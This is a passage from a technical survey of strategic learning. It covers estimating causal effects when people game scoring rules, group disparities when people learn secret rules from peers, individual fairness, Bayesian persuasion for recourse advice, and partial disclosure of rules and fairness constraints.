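Harris and colleagues tested the method on semi-synthetic data, using the records of 1,000 real students to generate applicants with SAT scores, high-school grade point averages (GPA) and college GPAs. They set the true effect of the SAT on college GPA to zero and that of high-school GPA to 0.5. Disadvantaged applicants start with an average SAT score of 800, against 1,000 for advantaged ones, and improve less for the same effort. Their college GPA is also a point lower on average, for reasons other than their SAT scores and high-school GPA.

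In each of 5,000 rounds, the simulated university posted a random rule to one applicant. Averaged over 10 runs, least squares wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raise college GPA by about 0.05, and more data did not correct the error. The instrument method's error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

The simulated responses were somewhat realistic. SAT scores rose by about 36 points for disadvantaged applicants and 91 for advantaged ones, while real students gain about 46 points between their first and second attempts. The admission rules were much less realistic. The SAT weight had a mean of 1 and a spread of 10, so in more than a third of the rounds a higher SAT score counted against the applicant. A university couldn't vary its formula nearly that much, so it would need more applicants to get the same precision. The simulated applicants also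 follow the model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on real ones.

### Better outcomes and better predictions

A university that wants its students to do well can use the vector h directly, because posting the rule w raises the average outcome by w·h. Among rules of a given length, the best one points in the direction of h, which usually differs from the direction of the true weights. If both features have a true weight of 1 but the second responds twice as strongly to the rule, h is (1, 2), and the best rule puts twice as much weight on the second feature. The best rule can reward a feature that has no effect of its own if the effort that goes into it also improves a feature that does.

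A decision-maker may instead want accurate predictions, and confounding makes this a different goal from finding the true weights. In the example with four applicants, a rule that gives the feature a weight of 0.5 and subtracts 0.25 predicts every outcome exactly. Advantaged applicants move to 2.5 and score 1, and disadvantaged ones move to 0.5 and score 0. Using the true weight of 0 gives everyone the same prediction. The first rule is accurate because the feature reveals an applicant's background, but it makes every applicant spend effort changing a feature that doesn't affect their outcome. Harris and colleagues also object that such rules are unfair.

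Finding the most accurate rule is hard because both the prediction and the outcome depend on w, and the squared error can have several local minima. If effort changes everyone's features in the same way, the decision-maker can use the estimates of A and w* to calculate the slope of the error correctly on average. In a one-feature simulation, following this slope led to the best rule, while a method that treated the features as fixed started from the same point and moved away from the best rule. In general, following the slope guarantees only a local minimum.

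### Is this as hard as causal inference?

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove that designing a rule that makes people improve is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Suppose an employer knows that open-source contributions and programming skill go together, but not which causes the other. The employer has a procedure that takes past data and a cost function, and either returns a rule that raises average outcomes or reports that none exists. The employer runs it with skill as the outcome and costs under which people can change only their contributions. If the procedure finds a rule, contributions improve skill; if it reports that none exists, skill must lead to contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair of variables reveals the direction of each link, which past data alone generally can't do.

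Harris and colleagues reply that a decision-maker who varies its rule has more than past data, because each new rule is an intervention and people's responses show its effects. Miller and colleagues allow for this. They mention that active intervention can determine the direction of causation, and they write that their results "are not hardness results per se". Their theorem is a good reason not to expect a well-designed rule from old records, and both of Wu's papers avoid this problem by collecting new data.

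### Hidden traits that respond to the rule

Harris and colleagues assume that the hidden trait is fixed, as family background is during an application. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) raises a more serious difficulty, because in its model agents can change hidden traits too, and the rule can give them a reason to.

Their example is a car insurer that sees whether customers own a car but not how defensively they drive. Owning a car doesn't directly affect accident costs, but people who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it. In the example, buying a car adds 1 to ownership and 2 to defensive driving, and each unit of defensive driving improves the outcome by 1. When the insurer raises the weight on ownership by 1, ownership goes up by 1 and the outcome by 2. The instrument method therefore estimates that ownership has an effect of 2, when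 its true effect is 0. The method fails because the insurer's rule affects the outcome through defensive driving, which isn't among the recorded features.

No other method can recover the true weights in general. Harris and colleagues give the example of a hidden feature that always equals the visible one. True weights of 1 and 1 then produce the same outcomes as weights of 2 and 0, however much data there is. Shavit and colleagues therefore recover the true weights only when the decision-maker sees every feature that matters.

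An insurer that wants fewer accidents can still use the number 2, since it is the actual effect of rewarding ownership. Shavit and colleagues find the rule with the best outcomes by posting a rule of all zeros, then one rule for each visible feature, and comparing average outcomes. This amounts to estimating h without solving for w*, so it works even when people change hidden traits in response to the rule.

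Harris and colleagues argue that their own model suits admissions better, because applicants can't easily change their background. But a rule that rewards test scores might also lead students to develop unrecorded study habits that help at university. The instrument method would then attribute the effect of those habits to test scores.

### What it costs to vary the rule

Learning from responses means experimenting on applicants. Two identical students could get different scores because they were scored with different formulas. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem unfair and suggest keeping the variation within acceptable limits, though this slows learning. Podimata notes that randomised rules can also cause legal problems. Shavit and colleagues add that testing rules makes decisions much less accurate in the short term.

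The decision-maker also has to wait for outcomes. If a university measures success by first-year grades, each batch in *Gaming Helps!* takes a year, and ten features could take ten years. Random rules require less waiting because a university can try all of them on one year's applicants, as long as each applicant learns their formula early enough to respond. But both methods need outcomes for everyone, and a university never sees the college grades of students it rejects.

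Harris and colleagues list linearity, full knowledge of the rule, rational responses and quadratic costs among their critical assumptions. The estimate of w* can be correct even if the last two fail. For example, if agents move only half as far as the formula predicts, the first stage measures that smaller response and the estimate is unaffected.

A curved relation between features and outcomes is more damaging. Suppose extra study helps up to a feature value of 3 and not beyond, and an agent starts at 2. Comparing weights 0 and 1 gives an estimated effect of 1, while comparing weights 1 and 2 gives 0. A single number can't describe this feature's effect, and the estimate depends on which rules the decision-maker posted. Both papers also leave out accept-or-reject decisions. Horowitz and Rosenfeld study classification with real changes in outcomes in *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023),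 but still consider the field "far from being applicable in real social settings".

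## When people differ in what they know and can change

The methods in the previous section assume that every applicant knows the rule. When a lender keeps its rule secret, applicants have to infer it from what happened to friends and relatives. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod and colleagues study how this affects groups whose members know different people. The decision-maker in their model knows the true weights, wants real outcomes to improve, and has to use one rule for everyone, as regulation often requires.

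### Learning the rule from peers

The first members of each group apply with unaltered features and get scores. Later members see both and fit a rule to them by least squares. The scores have no noise, so what a group can learn depends only on how much its early applicants' features varied. If none of them ever had a business loan, their scores contain no information about the weight on business loans.

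When many rules fit the data equally well, agents pick the one with the shortest weight vector, which puts no weight on anything the data leave undetermined. Bechavod and colleagues justify this by risk aversion, since effort on a feature of unknown weight may leave the score unchanged or even lower it.

The weighted sums of the feature vectors in group g form a subspace. Any rule w splits into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part adds nothing to any member's score. Members therefore learn P_g w, where the projection matrix P_g keeps the part inside the subspace and drops the perpendicular part. For example, if the rule is (0.6, 0.2), a group whose second feature is always zero learns (0.6, 0). A group whose two features are always equal learns only that the weights add up to 0.8, and estimates them as (0.4, 0.4).

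A change Δ costs a member of group g ½Δ·C_gΔ. The cost matrix C_g allows some features to be harder to change than others, and a change in one feature to make a change in another cheaper. The agent maximises P_g w·Δ − ½Δ·C_gΔ, whose slope is zero when C_gΔ = P_g w. The best response is therefore

x′ = x + C_g⁻¹P_g w.

If agents know the whole rule and C_g is the identity matrix ("unit costs" from here on), this is the familiar x + w.

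### The rule that raises outcomes most

The real outcome in group g rises by w*·C_g⁻¹P_g w. Adding up two groups gives v·w, where

v = (P₁C₁⁻¹ + P₂C₂⁻¹)w*.

Bechavod and colleagues limit the rule to length 1, because otherwise larger weights would always bring larger improvements. The best rule is then v scaled to length 1. Each group counts equally, whatever its size.

In one example, the true weights are (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Group 1 learns the weights on features 1 and 3, group 2 learns those on features 2 and 3, and both have unit costs.

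| Posted rule | Group 1's change | Group 2's change | Gain in each group | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), the true weights | (2/3, 0, 1/3) | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 5/9 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | (0.58, 0, 0.58) | (0, 0.58, 0.58) | 0.58 | 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 |

Equal weights are best here because v = (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The third feature has half the effect of the others, but both groups respond to it.

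### When one group ends up worse off

The rule that maximizes the total outcome across groups can lower outcomes in one group. In the paper's main example, only feature 2 affects the outcome, so w* = (0, 1). Group 1's two features are always negatives of each other, as in (−1, 1), so it learns only the difference between the two weights. Group 2 learns only the weight on feature 1. The cost matrices have rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) for group 1, and (4, −4) and (−4, 8) for group 2. The formula gives v = (−1.25, 1.5), which scales to the rule (−0.64, 0.77).

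| Group | What it learns | Change in features | Change in outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (−0.70, 0.70) | (−4.93, 2.11) | +2.11 |
| 2 | (−0.64, 0) | (−0.32, −0.16) | −0.16 |

In group 1, raising feature 2 takes less effort when feature 1 is lowered, so the best rule has a negative weight on feature 1. In group 2, the easiest way to lower feature 1 also lowers feature 2 by half as much, so the same incentive makes outcomes worse. Under the rule (1, 0), group 2 would instead gain 0.25 and group 1 would lose 1.5. Posting the true weights would harm nobody, but the total gain would be 1.5 instead of 1.95.

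If both groups had unit costs in this example, group 2 would change only feature 1, which has no effect on the outcome. Bechavod and colleagues state that the harm can't occur when one group's cost matrix is a multiple of the other's, no matter how much the groups' information differs.

This is correct when each group sees some features and not others, as in the three-feature example, but not in general. With the same two groups, unit costs for both, and true weights of (1, 4) scaled to length 1, the best rule is about (−0.32, 0.95). Group 2 lowers feature 1 and loses about 0.08, while group 1 gains about 0.46, so differences in information can cause harm on their own. The published proof assumes that z·P₂P₁z is nonnegative for every vector z, which holds only when the two projections give the same result in either order.

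Several conditions do rule it out:

- The groups' subspaces are perpendicular, so that nothing one group knows overlaps with what the other knows. Costs can then be anything.
- Each group sees a subset of the features, and the cost matrices are proportional.
- The decision-maker posts the true weights, and changes inside the part a group understands don't affect the cost of changes outside it.

Under the last condition, if the rule that maximizes total improvement harms no group, then any mixture of that rule and the true weights also harms no group. A decision-maker can then give up some improvement for accuracy without making any group worse off.

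### How unequal the gains can be

Even if both groups improve, one may improve much more. Bechavod and colleagues bound the difference with a quantity they call the information overlap proxy,

r = ‖P₁w* − P₂w*‖.

Despite its name, r is zero when the groups learn the same thing about the true weights, and it grows as what they learn differs more. With unit costs, the difference in gains is the absolute value of (P₁w* − P₂w*)·w. This can't exceed r, since w has length 1, but it can be far below r. In the three-feature example, the difference is zero even though r is about 0.94.

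The researchers computed both quantities on two public datasets: Taiwan-Credit, with 24 features of credit-card clients, and Adult, with 14 features from US census records. They split people by traits that plausibly shape social circles, and assumed each group knew only the five directions in which its data were largest. They fitted w* to the records by least squares and assumed unit costs.

| Dataset and split | Difference in gains | Bound r |
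| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan-Credit, age (up to 25 or older) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan-Credit, education (university or high school) | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan-Credit, marital status | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult, age (up to 35 or older) | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Adult, country (Western or other) | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Adult, education (high school or less) | 0.20 | 0.77 |

For Adult, the education split separates people with at least a high-school degree from those without one. Every group improved in all six comparisons. The bound is a poor predictor of which gaps are large, because the education split in Taiwan-Credit has the smallest gap but that dataset's highest bound.

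These results come from applying the model to real feature data. Neither dataset records anyone learning a rule from friends or changing a feature in response. The "true" weights are ordinary least squares estimates, which hidden traits can bias. The choice of five directions largely determines what each group knows.

In a further test with random cost matrices, outcomes fell for one age group in Taiwan-Credit. This is weak evidence because the paper describes drawing each matrix entry between −1 and 1. Matrices drawn that way would almost always give some changes a negative cost, which the model doesn't allow.

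A decision-maker could also limit inequality directly. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, keep the model of peer learning and let a change in one feature cause changes in others. An outside party, such as a regulator, chooses which features people should work on, and the decision-maker caps how much groups can differ in their effort on those features. In simulations on the Adult dataset, where the desirable features were education, occupation and type of employer, the cap reduced accuracy most when the groups were split by education, itself one of the desirable features.

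### Equally qualified people with different scores

People can also differ in how easily they change features that don't affect their qualifications. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, where everyone knows the rule, Harris and colleagues show that two equally qualified people can receive different decisions because of this difference.

They call two agents similar if they start with the same values of the features that affect the outcome and are equally able to change them. In the earlier response x′ = x + Mw, the distance between two agents is the difference in their starting values x on the features with non-zero true weights, plus the difference in the entries of M that involve at least one such feature. A rule is individually fair if no two agents' scores differ by more than this distance.

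The true weights, scaled to length 1, meet this standard because features that don't matter have no influence on the score. Other rules can fail it. Suppose two students have the same grades and the same ability to improve them, but only one family can rent a better car for the visit day. If that family's entry in M is 4 and the weight on cars is 0.5, the family raises the car feature by 2 and the score by 1. At a weight of 1, the score rises by 4. The gap grows with the square of the weight because the weight determines both how much the family raises the feature and how much each unit adds to the score.

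Harris and colleagues' own example has n features, half of which matter. The two agents are identical except that, on each feature that doesn't matter, one has an entry of n in M and the other has zero. If the rule gives each of those n/2 features a weight of at least 1/√n, the scores differ by at least

n × (n/2) × (1/n) = n/2.

The gap is 5 with 10 features and 50 with 100, although the two agents are equally qualified and have the same real outcome. It grows without limit only because the advantage in gaming also grows with n. If the advantaged agent's entries stayed at 1, the same weights would give a gap of ½.

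A regulator would find it hard to apply this test, because it depends on starting values and abilities that nobody observes directly. It also leaves out hidden traits that affect outcomes in other ways. Two students can count as similar, and would get the same score under the true weights, even if one is likely to do worse at university because of family circumstances.

### The case for disclosing the rule

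If agents know the whole rule and the decision-maker posts the true weights, outcomes in each group rise by w*·C_g⁻¹w*. This is always positive, so no group is made worse off, whatever its costs. Bechavod and colleagues see this as a reason for even a bank that cares mainly about accuracy to be transparent, because it can post its most accurate rule and every group will still improve. In the three-feature example, disclosing the true weights raises outcomes by 1 in each group, for a total of 2, compared with 1.15 under the best secret rule.

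The guarantee covers only the true weights. In the example where group 2 loses 0.16, it would still lose about 0.06 if both groups learned the whole rule and the decision-maker recalculated the best rule for the total, because the groups' costs would still have opposing effects.

The model also leaves out the main reason for secrecy, which is that disclosure can make a scoring rule less accurate. In the model, when people change their features, the outcome changes according to the true weights, so disclosing those weights can't make them less accurate. In the Kenyan experiment, disclosure did reduce accuracy.

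### Recommending actions instead

A lender that won't publish its decision rule can still advise applicants on what to do. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, including Wu, 2021) studies such advice. Recourse means a way for people to get a better decision. In Bayesian persuasion, an economic model due to Kamenica and Gentzkow, an informed party commits in advance to a policy for what it will reveal.

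Here the lender and the applicant start with the same beliefs about what the rule will be. Before training the rule, the lender announces how it will turn the rule into recommendations. It then trains the rule, keeps it secret and recommends an action. The applicant updates their beliefs and follows the advice only if it is worthwhile on average.

In the simplest case the only action is paying off debt, at a cost c, and going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. Paying may be pointless because the applicant would fail anyway, pointless because they would pass anyway, or decisive. Let p be the probability that it is decisive. The lender always recommends paying when it is decisive, and otherwise recommends it with probability q. An applicant who follows the advice gains 2 − c in the decisive case and loses c in the others, so the advice is worth following as long as

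p(2 − c) ≥ q(1 − p)c.

With p = 1/4 and c = 1, the lender can set q as high as 1/3. It then recommends paying in half of all cases, and the applicant always complies. If the lender disclosed the rule, the applicant would pay only in the quarter of cases where paying is decisive. If it revealed nothing, the applicant would never pay, because the expected benefit of 0.5 is less than the cost.

The advantage to the lender can be very large. If paying changes the loan decision 1% of the time and costs 0.0201, the lender can get the applicant to pay in more than 99% of cases, compared with 1% if it discloses and none if it stays silent. Almost all of those payments have no effect on the decision.

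The paper's summary states that such advice never leaves either side worse off in expectation. For the applicant, this holds compared with learning nothing. In the example with p = 1/4, the applicant's average net gain from the advice is zero, while disclosing the rule would have given them 1/4. The lender gets more debt repaid by using up the benefit the applicant would have had from knowing the rule. The applicant may still benefit from having less debt, but the model doesn't count this in their payoff.

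With more features and actions, the lender can group all possible rules into regions so that any given action has the same consequences for the applicant under every rule in a region. The lender can then find the best policy by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with one probability for each action in each region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of features, so Harris and colleagues also give a faster approximate method that samples possible rules.

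They tried the policy in simulations based on 9,282 customers with home-equity credit lines, using four features and invented costs and effects for the actions. In every setting, it did at least as well for the lender as disclosure or silence, as any optimal policy must, since the lender could always imitate either. They also found, more usefully, that its advantage was larger when applicants were less certain about the rule.

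The lender has to know each applicant's costs and beliefs, and the advice has to stay private because applicants who compare recommendations may be able to reconstruct the rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* studies people who do share information with their peers.

### Agents with prior beliefs

Agents in the peer-learning model treat any weight they can't infer as zero. Real applicants usually have some idea of what lenders look for, and may get partial information from the lender as well. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, give agents both. Each group's prior belief is centred on P_g w with variance γ², and the decision-maker releases the rule with added noise of variance σ². An agent who combines the two correctly believes, on average,

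(1 − β)P_g w + βw, where β = γ²/(γ² + σ²).

β is 1 under full disclosure and 0 under no disclosure, when the average response is the same as in the peer-learning model. If both groups have unit costs and the rule has length 1, their average score gains differ by at most (1 − β)‖P₁w − P₂w‖. The overlap bound therefore still applies when agents have prior beliefs of this kind, and it shrinks to zero as the decision-maker approaches full disclosure.

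When costs differ, disclosure no longer closes the gap, because the group with lower costs can do more with the same information. Suppose one feature has a weight of 1, and changing it by Δ costs one group ½Δ² and the other Δ². Under full disclosure, their net gains are 1/2 and 1/4. If agents instead treat a noisy signal with variance σ² as the true weight, the low-cost group's expected lead is ¼(1 − σ²). The lead disappears at σ² = 1, and at σ² = 9 the low-cost group is behind by 2, because it puts more effort into acting on misleading signals.

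For agents who weigh the signal against a prior belief, the gap stays bounded, and Avasarala and colleagues find that it is often smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure. This is a doubtful argument for withholding information, because in the example with naive agents, noise equalizes the two groups' net gains by reducing both to zero.

Uncertainty also affects which features people work on. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) find that agents with incomplete information prefer features with a high expected effect and little uncertainty about it. These often aren't the features the decision-maker wants them to improve. Agents in the peer-learning model show an extreme form of this caution, responding only to the part of the rule they can infer.

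Disclosure can also cover the fairness constraints on a rule, such as a requirement to accept equal shares of two groups. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that publishing such a constraint can widen the gap it was meant to close, because advantaged applicants can exploit it better. They argue that hiding it leads to the rejection of more qualified people. Their compromise is to publish a list of possible constraints without saying which one applies. In their experiments, this gave smaller gaps and accepted more qualified applicants than either publishing or hiding the constraint. But they also prove that applicants who keep applying eventually work out the actual constraint, so the long-run result may be close to full disclosure, including its risk of widening the gap.
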